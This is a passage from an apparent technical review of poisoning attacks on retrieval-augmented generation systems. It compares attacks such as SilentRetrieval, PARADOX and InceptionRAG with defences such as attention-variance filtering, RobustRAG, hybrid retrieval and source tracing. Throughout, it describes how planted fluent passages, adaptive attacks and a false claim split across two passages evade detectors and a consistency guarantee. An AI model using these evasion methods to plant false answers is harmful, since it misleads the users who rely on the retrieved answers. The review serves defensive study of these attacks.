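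$$\sqrt{\frac{2.88 + 1.50}{150}} \approx 0.17$$

The actual difference is 0.52, or about three standard errors. Even with the most scattered ratings the scale allows, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 tries. The same calculation gives at least 2.7 standard errors for each of the other three scales. This treats the documents as independent, which seems reasonable for a random sample. Reducing the ratings to a yes-or-no flag discarded most of this information.

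The planted documents were noticeably worse than genuine text on average, but most did not look bad enough for readers to flag. The panel flagged 14.7 percent of the planted documents and 7.3 percent of the genuine ones. At those rates, its precision on Qian's store would be 1.9 percent, hardly better than the perplexity filter's 1.7 percent.

The test conditions could have biased the result in either direction. Half of the documents came from two much clumsier attacks, which probably made SilentRetrieval's text look better by comparison. But the readers knew they were judging suspiciousness, which an ordinary website visitor would not be looking for. Qian also asked whether each passage looked factual, not whether it was true, so the ratings don't show what a reader who knew the subject would notice.

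In a smaller but more realistic study, Qian formatted 150 passages as Wikipedia paragraphs, 50 from each of the same three attacks, and asked three volunteers with editing experience whether each would get past the patrollers who check new pages. They said yes for 78 percent of SilentRetrieval's passages, 34 percent of PoisonedRAG's and 12 percent of the gibberish. The study included no genuine paragraphs, so it is unclear whether 78 percent is low or about normal for genuine new text. The volunteers also saw only the text, whereas a real patroller can look up the account that added it and what else it has written.

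### Detectors that use more than fluency

Qian tried three other detectors. For the first, Qian asked GPT-4 to judge each document. The second measured how far a document's vector lies from those of clean documents, allowing for how widely the clean ones spread (the Mahalanobis distance). The third was a simplified version of the learned detector RAGuard, trained on the gibberish passages.

| Detector | Zhong and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | GASLITE | SilentRetrieval |
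|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 94.2% | 78.6% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.3% | 71.4% | 24.6% | 14.2% |
| Vector distance | 72.4% | 58.9% | 38.4% | 31.6% |
| Simplified RAGuard | 67.8% | 52.3% | 41.7% | 34.2% |

The detectors that caught the least gibberish caught the most fluent text. GPT-4's figure for SilentRetrieval is almost the same as the human readers' 14.7 percent, perhaps because both mostly react to how a passage reads. The other two detectors use information besides fluency, which may help them detect the words that raise a document's rank.

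Qian gives no false-positive rates for these three detectors, so it is unclear how useful it is to catch a third of the poisoned documents. If RAGuard wrongly flags 5 percent of clean text, about 6 percent of the documents it flags in Qian's store are poisoned. If it wrongly flags 20 percent, only 1.6 percent are, and the detector is no more useful than the perplexity filter.

A detector trained on fluent planted text would probably do better than one trained on gibberish, but Kumar and Sahaym found that learned detectors can depend on accidental features of the text used to test them. They deleted only the target question that opens each PoisonedRAG passage. The retriever still returned 93 percent of the passages, but the share that another RAGuard filter missed rose from 19 to 76 percent. At least eight of the 21 evaluations they reviewed tested defences on passages that contained the question.

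Their own detector had learned to flag short passages. It caught every planted medical passage until they padded the passages to a normal length with shuffled, meaningless words, and then it missed 98.6 percent. SilentRetrieval's documents begin as genuine passages of about 100 tokens, and the attack doesn't need to copy the question into them. A detector that relied on short length or a copied question would probably miss most of them.

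### How the collection changes the result

SilentRetrieval works less well in larger stores. Qian varied the number of passages in the store while keeping one planted document for each question. The results for the two largest stores in this table come from a sample of 1,500 questions.

| Passages in the store | Hit rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
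| 1 million | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 21 million | 74.2% | 41.5% |

The success rate fell by 18 points and the hit rate by only 12. A larger store seems to protect the answer in two ways. More genuine passages compete with the planted one for a place in the top ten, and those that get in are probably more relevant, so the model has better evidence against the false claim. Still, making the store 210 times larger cut the attack's success rate by less than a third.

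The subject of the collection may also matter. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) compared 67,941 documents from a question-and-answer site about computer security with 96,561 Wikipedia articles. The attacks planted harmful instructions, such as how to get around a login system. Words such as "bypass" and "injection" are routine on the security site but rare on Wikipedia, so Thornton expected the planted documents to blend in on the security site and stand out on Wikipedia.

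These are the best F1 scores for four detectors:

| What the detector looked for | Wikipedia | Security site | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 | 40 |
| Distance from the average document | 0.182 | 0.014 | 13 |
| Documents that keep turning up together | 0.182 | 0.003 | 62 |
| Documents retrieved mainly for sensitive questions | 0.632 | 0.171 | 3.7 |

Thornton summarises this as a 13- to 62-fold difference in how hard the attacks are to detect. That range leaves out the last detector, which performed best on both collections and had by far the smallest gap. The large ratios mostly come from dividing a poor score by one close to zero. The test also had only nine attacks per collection, so detecting one more could change a ratio considerably.

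At a fixed false-positive rate, the rare-word detector's gap between the two sites shrinks from a factor of 40 to 1.5. When it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of documents, it caught all of the planted ones on Wikipedia and two-thirds of them on the security site. These figures also conflict with the F1 scores. If the security site contained six planted documents, catching four of them with 68 false alarms would give an F1 of about 0.10, ten times the reported best score. The conflict would be worse with more planted documents. Technical vocabulary probably does hide planted technical text to some extent, but we can't tell how much from Thornton's results.

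The type of text in the collection also affects how well a perplexity filter works. Thornton estimates that ordinary web text has a perplexity of 20 to 40 and technical documentation 50 to 80, so Qian's cut-off of 50, which suits Wikipedia passages, would flag most genuine manuals.

### Adding keyword search

Another kind of defence makes planted documents harder to retrieve rather than trying to identify them. Hybrid retrieval combines the usual comparison of vectors with BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives more weight to rare words. A document whose vector was tuned to match a question may not contain the question's words, in which case it scores badly on the BM25 half of the ranking.

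*RAGuard* (2026), which describes another defence with that name, reports a large effect of this kind for planted documents that targeted vector search. Against BM25 alone, the documents had no success when they made up 5 to 20 percent of the store, and succeeded 1.1 percent of the time at 30 percent.

Thornton tested hybrid retrieval with 50 attacks on the security site. Each attack planted two documents meant to work together. With vector search alone, the system retrieved both documents in 38 percent of the attacks. With hybrid retrieval, it never retrieved both at any of the three mixtures of keyword and vector scores that Thornton tried.

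This result is clear, but it covers only retrieval. Thornton counted an attack as fully successful if the system retrieved both documents for the target question and harmless questions retrieved them less than 30 percent of the time. The second condition is the test of stealth, and it doesn't measure how well the text reads. By the full standard, success fell from three attacks in 50 to none, which could easily be chance.

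Thornton then tried an adaptive attack that targeted the keyword and vector scores together. Against the defended system, it got both documents retrieved every time and succeeded fully in 20 to 44 percent of 25 trials. The ordinary attack had done worse against the undefended system, with 38 percent retrieval and 6 percent full success. The paper presents the adaptive result as a partial success for the defence, but it compares the adaptive attack's full success rate with the ordinary attack's retrieval rate.

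The comparison is also unfair to the defence, because Thornton ran the adaptive attack on a sample of only 2,000 documents, where planted text has much less competition. In a Wikipedia sample of the same size, hybrid retrieval did not stop even the ordinary attack, and the system retrieved both documents in every trial. Testing the adaptive attack on the full security collection, with and without hybrid retrieval, would show how much protection the defence gives.

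Thornton recommends giving keywords at least half of the weight, but those settings were weaker against the adaptive attack. The attack succeeded 44 percent of the time with 70 percent of the weight on keywords, and 20 percent of the time with 30 percent on keywords.

SilentRetrieval starts from a passage that already answers the question, so its documents probably contain most of the relevant keywords even though the attack doesn't target them. Hybrid retrieval, which also matches keywords, lowered the attack's success rate only from 57.5 to 52.3 percent.

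### Re-sorting and combined defences

Re-sorting the candidates with a second model did somewhat more, lowering SilentRetrieval's success rate to 46.8 percent. Other researchers found anything from almost no protection to almost complete protection. When Choi and colleagues added re-sorting, PARADOX still cut accuracy on Natural Questions to 6.5 percent. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) split documents into short chunks before re-sorting them. Accuracy under PARADOX was then 42.2 percent, close to the 45.1 percent without an attack. With GPT-4o answering, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88 to 13 percent and Joint-GCG's from 94 to 32 percent.

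Splitting text into chunks may explain part of the disagreement. Nie and colleagues argue that it breaks up the planted text, so that no single chunk has everything the attack needs, and that the second model prefers passages that directly answer the question. But PoisonedRAG's passages are typically about 36 words long, so most would fit whole into the longest chunks tested, which had 512 characters. With chunks that long, re-sorting would have to provide most of the protection, and it provided much less in the other two studies. An adaptive attack that Nie and colleagues designed for such a system still succeeded 92 percent of the time with GPT-4o.

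Qian also combined defences. One of them has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then takes a vote.

| Defence | Hit rate, top 10 | Attack success rate | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 57.5% | normal |
| Hybrid retrieval | 79.2% | 52.3% | not reported |
| Re-sorting | 73.2% | 46.8% | 0.12 seconds longer |
| Hybrid retrieval and re-sorting | 67.3% | 41.5% | 0.12 seconds longer |
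| Vote over ten passages | 84.6% | 31.4% | 10 times normal |
| All three, five passages | 67.3% | 25.6% | 6 times normal |
| All three, ten passages | 67.3% | 21.3% | 11 times normal |

Using a retriever that the attacker can't copy would help about as much as combining hybrid retrieval with reranking. When the attacker developed the attack on Contriever and the system used one of five other retrievers, the attack's success rate averaged 39.3 percent.

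An attacker who knows about the defences can recover some of the lost success rate with little harm to fluency. An adaptive version of SilentRetrieval succeeded 44.1 percent of the time against hybrid retrieval and re-sorting, up from 41.5 percent for the standard version. The mean perplexity of its documents rose from 32.4 to 35.7, still well under the limit of 50, and each document took 51 minutes to make instead of 15. Qian tested this only against the smallest of three re-sorting models and did not try an adaptive attack on the vote.

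The lowest success rate, 21.3 percent, is the same rate Qian measured for planted documents with no false claim in them. The combined defences may therefore have removed the claim's entire effect, leaving only ordinary errors and mistakes by the judge. To check, Qian would have to run the defended system with no planted documents and count how often GPT-4 still reports a success. The same run would show how many ordinary questions the system answers correctly with all three defences in place, which Qian does not report. A vote could easily lower that number when only one of the ten passages contains the right answer.

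## Detecting a passage by its influence on the answer

Even a planted passage that reads perfectly has to change the answer for the attack to work. If the archive's system retrieves nine passages crediting Ada Kessel and one crediting Tobias Renn, but answers "Tobias Renn", the one passage has outweighed the other nine. Choudhary and colleagues try to detect poisoned passages by measuring how much each passage influences the answer.

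### The guessing game

Their definition of stealth is a game between an attacker and a defender, with an arbiter who runs it:

1. The arbiter picks a question and retrieves *k* passages from the clean store.
2. The attacker, who knows the whole system, writes poisoned passages. They may make up no more than a fixed share of the *k*.
3. The arbiter builds another set of *k* passages that includes the poisoned ones.
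4. The arbiter gives the defender the question and both sets, in random order, and the defender guesses which set contains the poison.

A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. The defender's advantage is the distance from that:

$$\text{Advantage} = \left|\Pr[\text{defender wins}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

An attack is *τ*-stealthy if no defender with feasible computing power has an advantage above *τ*, and perfectly stealthy if *τ* is zero. An experiment can therefore disprove an attack's stealth but can't prove it, because a better defender might exist.

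Choudhary and colleagues' own defender measures how unevenly the model's attention falls across each set and picks the more uneven one. It won 78 percent of the time on average, an advantage of 0.28. Its win rate was higher on two datasets of questions about recent news (84 percent) than on Natural Questions (68 percent).

Detection would be harder in a working system than it was for this defender. A working system retrieves one set of passages, with no clean version to compare it with, so it has to judge whether that set is suspicious by some fixed standard. The 78 percent also covers only attacks that had succeeded against an undefended system. This selects the cases in which the planted passage had the most influence, although leaving out failed attacks is reasonable because they do less harm.

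However, a cleverer defender could probably win much more often, so an advantage of 0.28 is a minimum, and likely a low one. With one poisoned passage in ten, the two sets share nine passages. The defender could read the two that differ and check which one contradicts the shared nine, which would be very easy in the bridge example.

### From attention to a score

As a language model writes each token of an answer, it gives a weight, called attention, to every earlier token. The weights control how much information the model takes from each. A model has many layers, and each layer has several "heads" that calculate their own weights. Choudhary and colleagues turn all of this into one number per passage:

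1. They average the weights over all layers and heads.
2. For each passage, they add up the attention that the answer's tokens give to the passage's tokens. They either count every token in the passage or only the five or ten that receive the most attention.
3. They divide each passage's total by the total for all the passages and multiply by 100.

If *a* is a passage's total from step 2, its share is

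$$s_t = 100 \times \frac{a_t}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i}$$

With ten relevant, clean passages, each gets roughly 10 percent of the model's attention, and later ones get slightly more because models tend to favour recent text. A planted passage disturbs this pattern because it contains the words of the wrong answer. When the model writes "Renn", much of its attention goes to the places where "Renn" appears in the passages. In successful attacks, the most-attended token in a poisoned passage received 2.5 to 6 times as much attention as the most-attended token in a clean one.

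The filter uses the variance of the shares, which measures how unequal they are. It reorders the passages by share, to reduce the effect of position, and calculates the shares again. If the variance is above a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the largest share and repeats the calculation. It stops when the variance falls below the threshold, or when it has removed as many passages as the defender expects to be poisoned. In the main experiments the defender expected one in ten passages to be poisoned, so the filter could remove only one passage per question.

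Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold at 26.2, which is the average variance plus one standard deviation, measured on clean retrievals for one set of questions with one model.

### A worked example

Take ten passages whose shares add up to 100, so the mean is 10. If one passage has a share of *s* and the other nine divide the rest equally, each of the nine is (*s* − 10)/9 below the mean. The variance is

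$$\frac{1}{10}\left[(s-10)^2 + 9\left(\frac{s-10}{9}\right)^2\right] = \frac{(s-10)^2}{9}$$

Setting this equal to 26.2 gives an *s* of about 25.4, so a single passage crosses the threshold when it receives about a quarter of the attention.

| Shares of attention | Variance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten passages with 10% each | 0 | The filter keeps all ten |
| One with 25.4%, nine with 8.3% | 26.2 | On the threshold |
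| One with 40%, nine with 6.7% | 100 | The filter removes the 40% passage |
| Two with 20%, eight with 7.5% | 25 | The filter keeps all ten |

In each of the last two rows, 40 percent of the attention goes to passages that stand out, but dividing it between two passages cuts the variance by three-quarters. An attacker could therefore benefit from spreading a claim over several passages. The last row only narrowly passes the filter, though. Some software divides by nine instead of ten when calculating variance, which would give 27.8, and the filter would then remove one of the two passages.

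The calculation does not depend on whether a passage is true. If the page with 40 percent of the attention is a genuine page about Kessel, the filter still removes it.

### What the filter achieved

Choudhary and colleagues tested five models (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o), all several generations old. They used five attacks and four sets of 100 questions, though not in every combination. Most of the passages came from Google Search. They put the poisoned passage among the ten passages themselves, so the results don't show whether a search engine would have returned it.

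They also compared the filter with simpler rules for choosing which passage to remove. The table gives attack success rates for PARADOX, PoisonedRAG, and a passage instructing the model to give a particular answer. Each rate is an average over three models and three sets of questions.

| Passage removed | PARADOX | PoisonedRAG | Direct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 18.9% | 43.6% |
| The one with the highest perplexity | 38.0% | 20.1% | 15.9% |
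| The one that a re-sorting model ranked most relevant | 11.1% | 7.1% | 4.2% |
| The one with the most attention, if the variance was too high | 3.7% | 6.8% | 7.8% |

The PARADOX column is the best evidence that a passage's influence on the answer can expose it even when it reads well. GPT-4 rated PARADOX's documents the most natural of the four attacks that Choi and colleagues compared. Removing the passage with the highest perplexity did not help against PARADOX, but the attention filter stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

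But removing the most relevant passage worked nearly as well overall, and it needs no attention weights. A planted passage usually ranks as highly relevant because it answers the question directly. However, this rule removes a passage even when none is planted, and probably the most useful one. Choudhary and colleagues don't report how this affects accuracy.

When it counted every token, their own filter removed a passage from 24 percent of clean questions on average, with false positives ranging from 9 percent on multiple-choice questions to 36 percent on Natural Questions. On the same two models, it removed the poisoned passage in 86 percent of successful attacks.

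These rates would make the filter a very poor alarm. If one question in a thousand had a poisoned passage that would otherwise succeed, only about one removal in 280 would be correct. But a wrong removal matters much less than a false alarm that somebody has to investigate, because the model still has nine passages to read.

Without an attack, the filter lowered accuracy from 62.5 to 58.5 percent across all five models and three sets of questions. With a poisoned passage present, it raised accuracy from 42.4 to 54.7 percent. On these figures, the filter would increase the total number of correct answers only if more than about a quarter of questions had a poisoned passage. A defender might still accept fewer correct answers, since an answer chosen by an attacker can do more harm than an ordinary mistake.

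### Length and repetition

The reported averages slightly overstate how well the filter works. For the three sets of questions that used Google Search, Choudhary and colleagues report attack success rates of 6.6, 6.0 and 4.8 percent with the filter. They calculated these averages using whichever of the three ways of counting tokens worked best for each model and attack, which a defender could not know in advance. Counting every token in all cases gives 7.5, 6.7 and 7.0 percent.

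The choice of how many tokens to count matters more than these small differences suggest, because counting every token favours long passages. Choudhary and colleagues wrote each PoisonedRAG text twice within its passage to simulate a strong attacker. The resulting passages were about 390 characters long, compared with about 190 for a genuine search result. On these passages, the defender in the guessing game won 67 percent of the time when it counted the top five tokens and 82 percent when it counted them all. On direct orders, which were no longer than genuine results, counting every token lowered the win rate from 86 to 81 percent. Kumar and Sahaym found that the poison stood out by its length or repetition in five of the 21 evaluations they reviewed, including this one.

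Counting every token worked badly with passages from Wikipedia, which tend to be much longer than search results. Attacks succeeded on 23 percent of questions on average, compared with 11 percent when the filter counted only the top five tokens. But the top-five setting also lowered accuracy on clean questions by 8 points on average, and by 16 points for Mistral on Natural Questions. Counting every token didn't seem to lower accuracy on clean questions. For Mistral and Llama 2, the reported accuracies are identical with and without this version of the filter, so either its removals made no net difference or the table contains a copying error.

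### Answering from each passage separately

Instead of measuring a passage's influence afterwards, a system can limit it from the start. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, do this with a method called RobustRAG. Their keyword version works like this:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, or says that it doesn't know.
2. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
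3. It discards keywords with low counts. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages.

For short answers, the cut-off was a fifth of the number of passages that produced an answer, up to a maximum of three. Suppose that six passages produce "Ada Kessel", one produces "Tobias Renn", and three produce nothing. The cut-off is 1.4, so the system discards "Tobias Renn", which has a count of one. Better writing in the Renn passage could not have raised that count. If five or fewer passages produce an answer, the cut-off is one or lower, and "Tobias Renn" reaches the last step.

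Another version reads the passages separately and adds up the resulting probabilities for each next token, which suits longer answers.

One passage can change each count by at most one, so Xiang and colleagues can work out every set of keywords an attacker could produce and check the answer to each. Unlike the attention filter, this method gives a guarantee that holds even against an adaptive attack. With one bad passage in ten, they could guarantee a correct answer for 69 to 71 percent of multiple-choice questions, 31 to 38 percent of short-answer news questions and 26 to 36 percent of Natural Questions, depending on the model and version.

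Choudhary and colleagues compared the two defences. These figures are averages over five models and two attacks (PoisonedRAG and direct orders), with the filter counting every token:

| Measure | Questions | No defence | Attention filter | RobustRAG, keyword version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | News, multiple choice | 24.3% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| Attack success rate | News, short answer | 32.5% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
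| Attack success rate | Natural Questions | 22.5% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Accuracy under attack | News, multiple choice | 44.4% | 54.1% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | News, short answer | 41.3% | 59.0% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy under attack | Natural Questions | 41.4% | 51.0% | 52.8% |

RobustRAG stopped more attacks than the filter on all three sets, and the filter was clearly more accurate on only one. The paper's headline gain of "up to 20%" therefore describes the best individual results, not the typical one. Without an attack, the filter's average accuracy was 58.5 percent, compared with 55.3 percent for RobustRAG.

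Even that advantage is uncertain, because RobustRAG did much worse in these tests than in its creators' own. With Mistral on the short-answer news questions, Xiang and colleagues report 71 percent accuracy without an attack and 72 percent under attack. Choudhary and colleagues report 56 percent and about 55 percent for the same defence, model and set of questions. Their scoring rule was stricter, rejecting any answer that also contained the attacker's answer, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

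They also say RobustRAG multiplies the amount of computation by the number of passages. Xiang and colleagues measured a much smaller slowdown, between 1.16 and 3.65 times, because the model reads only one short passage for each separate answer.

RobustRAG's main weakness is with questions that link facts from different passages, because no single passage contains the answer. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran an adapted version of the keyword method on 100 HotpotQA questions, with one planted passage each. It removed the attacker's answer from 15 responses and introduced it into 15 others, so the total did not change. On Natural Questions, the total fell by 22. (They counted any mention of the answer, even a sceptical one.)

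Letting the model read passages in small groups would help with such questions, but it would weaken the guarantee because one bad passage could then affect a larger share of the answers. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests, using groups of three eliminated a 7-point loss in accuracy when no passages were poisoned.

When Choudhary and colleagues combined the two defences, applying the filter and then the keyword method, the attack success rate averaged only 1.2 percent.

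### When the assumptions fail

Choudhary and colleagues state four assumptions behind the filter. Each describes a situation that an attacker or an ordinary collection could easily violate.

The filter relies on poisoned passages being a minority. When four passages in ten were poisoned, PoisonedRAG succeeded 33 percent of the time despite the filter. In Zou and colleagues' original test, nearly all five retrieved passages were planted, so no single one would stand out. Dahal and Xiong found the same problem with a detector that looks for unusual retrieval scores. It stopped 59 of the 60 responses that contained the attacker's answer when one of the five passages was planted, but none when all five were. No method that only compares the retrieved passages with one another can solve this, because most of them support the attacker's answer.

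**The genuine passages agree, and at least two contain the correct answer.** In a town archive, the designer of a minor bridge may well appear on only one page. The other nine passages might cover floods, traffic and the history of Marlow Street. The model would then take its answer from the Kessel page, which might receive 40 percent of the attention. The filter would remove that page, and the system would lose the right answer even though no attacker was involved.

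Adding an attacker's page makes the filter's choice arbitrary. If the Kessel page and the attacker's Renn page each receive about 30 percent of the attention and the other eight receive 5 percent each, the variance is again 100. The filter removes whichever of the two has slightly more attention, then stops. If that is the Kessel page, the filter has removed the only evidence against the attacker's claim. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge this limit but don't report how often a correct answer appeared in only one passage. Such cases might explain some of the 36 percent false-positive rate on Natural Questions.

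Defenders can calculate the scores from another model's attention weights when the target model's are unavailable. OpenAI does not reveal GPT-4o's weights, so the researchers used Mistral's. The average success rate of PoisonedRAG and direct orders against GPT-4o still fell from 24 to 7 percent. Since Mistral's attention played no part in producing GPT-4o's answers, this suggests that the score partly reflects how closely a passage matches the answer.

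Wen and colleagues' universal attack on GraphRAG does not promote a particular answer, so there is no planted answer to notice. Even their targeted attack could be difficult to filter, because the false claim may end up in a community summary alongside many true ones, and removing the summary would remove those too.

### Is the conflict fundamental?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the trade-off between effectiveness and stealth is fundamental, because a successful attack must have an abnormal influence on the response. Whether they are right depends on how one defines influence.

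Researchers often define a passage's influence by what happens when it is removed. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry count a piece of text as influential if removing it would substantially affect what the model writes (*Learning to Attribute with Attention*, 2025). *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) similarly tests whether the answer changes. If the archive's system answers "Renn" with the planted page and "Kessel" without it, the page was influential by this definition, whatever its style. Each of the nine Kessel pages has almost no influence individually, because removing one leaves eight others that support the same answer. The argument for detecting a passage by its influence is therefore very strong when a well-covered question has one planted passage.

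Influence-based detection is much weaker when there is little genuine evidence. A single page that holds the only correct answer is also highly influential, so influence alone can't distinguish it from a planted one. Identifying abnormal influence requires a normal pattern for comparison, and that pattern depends on how many genuine passages the system retrieves and whether they agree.

Removing a passage can also fail to reveal the real source of a claim. *Did the Model Use That?* treats a text as having no influence if the model would have given the same answer without it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) points out that when other passages or the model's own memory support a claim, removing its source changes little. Across six models, removing one passage at a time identified the sources of claims with an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.67. If an attacker plants two passages that make the same claim,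 removing either one alone could leave the answer unchanged.

Attention is an even less direct measure of influence. Choudhary and colleagues use it as a proxy that takes little compute, and say explicitly that they do not claim it measures cause. Their filter averages attention over heads and layers, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe as unreliable. In one of the latter's examples, one head focused on the numbers relevant to a question about American football, while two others focused on apparently unrelated text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues got much better results by using removal experiments to learn how much weight to give each head. A filter built on those learned weights might be more accurate, although they did not test one against poisoning.

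Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) independently found in *When Context Bites* that attention concentrates on poisoned documents. Their detector, D-SCAN, distinguished poisoned retrievals from clean ones with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.93. The signal was stronger when the attack succeeded, but it was also present when the attack failed. This can help defenders catch failed attempts, but it also means that concentrated attention does not always indicate a changed answer.

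Some of the signal in D-SCAN's test may have come from how the researchers built it. Kumar and Sahaym found that the planted documents had 119 to 162 words, while the clean ones all had 100. Word count alone could separate the two groups with an AUC of 0.999.

Adaptive attacks on the attention filter succeeded up to 35 percent of the time but took about a thousand times as much computation as an ordinary attack. Their success is stronger evidence against using attention to measure influence than against the argument that a planted passage can be detected by its influence, because removing the passage would probably still have restored the correct answer in many of these cases. A defender could check this directly by generating ten more answers, each with a different one of the ten passages left out, but doing so for every question would take a lot of computation.

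Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could make a passage's influence too hard to detect with any feasible amount of computing, even though evidence of that influence exists. Until someone answers that question, "fundamental" is too strong a word for the trade-off as a whole. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a single passage overturning several agreeing ones is hard to hide from a defender who has enough computing power to test its influence.

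### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

A system can save this effort for answers that somebody has reported as wrong. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, describe a tool called RAGOrigin that starts from such a report. If a local historian complains that the archive's system named Renn, the tool works backwards in four steps:

1. It ranks the stored texts by their similarity to the question and divides them into blocks, each as large as a normal retrieval.
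2. It runs the system on one block after another until enough of them no longer produce "Tobias Renn". This reduces a store of millions of texts to a short list.
3. It scores each text on the list by its similarity to the question in the retriever's vectors, by how well its meaning fits the question, and by how much it contributes to the wrong answer.
4. It averages the scores and uses a clustering algorithm to separate the poisoned texts from the rest, so nobody has to choose a cut-off.

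RAGOrigin doesn't need access to attention weights or other model internals. Zhang and colleagues tested it with 15 attacks on seven collections, the largest of which had 16.7 million texts, and report that it consistently found the responsible texts with high accuracy.

The historian's complaint also supplies outside knowledge that the answer is false, which the attention filter lacks. The tool can therefore work even when planted passages outnumber genuine ones. But it runs only after the attack has succeeded at least once and someone has recognised the false answer. Zhang and colleagues also assume that users report errors honestly. A malicious report that "Ada Kessel" is wrong could direct the tool at the genuine page.

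An earlier tool, RAGForensics, prompts a language model to identify the texts behind a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found that it fails when an attacker disguises the connection between the texts and the answer. *InceptionRAG* instead uses RAGForensics as a filter before the model answers.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) introduces TRACE, a method that doesn't need a report. TRACE looks for the tokens in a document that carry the attacker's answer, without being given that answer beforehand. It detected poisoned text better than RAGForensics did and took less time per question.

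Similar methods can search a single long input. *TracLLM* (2025) repeatedly narrows down groups of texts to find those that contributed most to an output, and *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention weights to find them.

Most of these tools identify whole passages, which is enough if the attacker added a new page. If the attacker edited an existing page, *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) aims to find the words responsible. The archive could then restore Kessel's name without deleting the rest of the page.

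## Spreading a false claim over several passages

A single planted page that credits Tobias Renn with designing the Marlow Street Bridge has to change the model's answer by itself, and its influence on the answer can expose it. *InceptionRAG* tests whether an attacker can avoid this by splitting the claim between two planted passages. Neither passage says that Renn designed the bridge, but the model infers it from the two together, so a filter that checks each passage for the false claim won't find it.

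*InceptionRAG* used questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, which is built from real web searches. The system retrieved ten passages per question, two of them planted. In the main tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the answers, and an attack counted as successful if the output contained the attacker's answer or a paraphrase of it. This rule seems adequate, because when people judged a sample of the answers, the resulting success rates were within five percentage points of the automatic ones.

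The attack works only if the system retrieves both passages. Thornton's paired documents were both retrieved in 38 percent of attacks on the security site, while InceptionRAG's pairs were retrieved for every question on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and for 95 percent on MS MARCO. InceptionRAG's passages repeat the user's question, which probably explains most of the difference.

### Five defences

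The attention filter removes a passage that receives an unusually large share of the model's attention. The other four defences use different evidence:

- FilterRAG, which Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) present in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, removes passages that are unusually dense in words related to the question and its likely answer.
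- ReliabilityRAG, from Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), keeps the largest set of passages that do not contradict one another.
- RAGForensics, from Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, has a language model judge whether each passage leads to a wrong answer.
- RAGDefender, which Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) describe in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, looks for passages that closely resemble one another.

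The table gives InceptionRAG's success rate against each defence. The last column gives PoisonedRAG's rate under the same conditions, including two planted passages out of ten.

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 90.3% | 83.3% | 32.3% |
| Attention filter | 72.3% | 75.3% | 60.0% | 16.7% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 56.5% | 78.6% | 76.0% | 20.1% |
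| RAGForensics | 48.0% | 51.0% | 54.0% | 9.2% |
| FilterRAG | 40.6% | 15.3% | 57.0% | 3.4% |
| RAGDefender | 28.9% | 24.4% | 42.3% | 1.0% |

The attention filter was least effective against InceptionRAG on Natural Questions, where it stopped fewer than one in five of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Removing either planted passage should normally prevent the inference, so the filter probably removed neither in most cases.

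This attack was adaptive, though, so the attacker could alter the text and try again when the attention filter blocked an attempt. The paper also doesn't say which model's attention the filter measured. Google does not publish Gemini's attention weights, so the researchers must have used another model's.

These figures don't show how detectable the attacks are, because *InceptionRAG* reports no false-positive rates for the five defences. A defence that removed half of all passages at random would also stop many attacks.

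The paper reports a "bypass rate", defined as the share of initially successful attacks that still succeed with the defence in place. For the attention filter on Natural Questions, this is 90.4 percent. But 90.4 percent of the 88.0 percent that succeeded without the filter is 79.6 percent, which is more than the 72.3 percent that succeeded with it. The 90.4 and 72.3 percent figures can't both be right if they cover the same questions and runs. Dividing 72.3 by 88.0 gives 82.2 percent.

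The reported bypass rate differs from this ratio in 12 of the 15 combinations of defence and dataset. It is too low in six of them, which could happen if some attacks succeeded only after a defence removed a genuine passage. It is too high in the other six, which the definition can't explain, so the ordinary success rates are safer to use than the bypass rates.

### How the attack gets past a guarantee

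ReliabilityRAG comes with a mathematical guarantee, and two planted passages out of ten are within its limit. The system works like this:

1. The model answers the question from each passage separately.
2. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers do not contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
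4. The model writes the final answer from the passages in that set.

Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of a planted passage entering the set shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows, if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages and the second model makes few enough mistakes.

Suppose six of the archive's pages credit Ada Kessel, three don't mention the designer, and one credits Renn. The Renn page contradicts six others, so the largest consistent set is the other nine pages. Now suppose the ten passages are instead six Kessel pages, two irrelevant pages and the two passages planted by InceptionRAG. Neither planted passage answers the question by itself, so neither contradicts any other passage. All ten reach the last step, where the model reads the planted passages together and draws the false conclusion.

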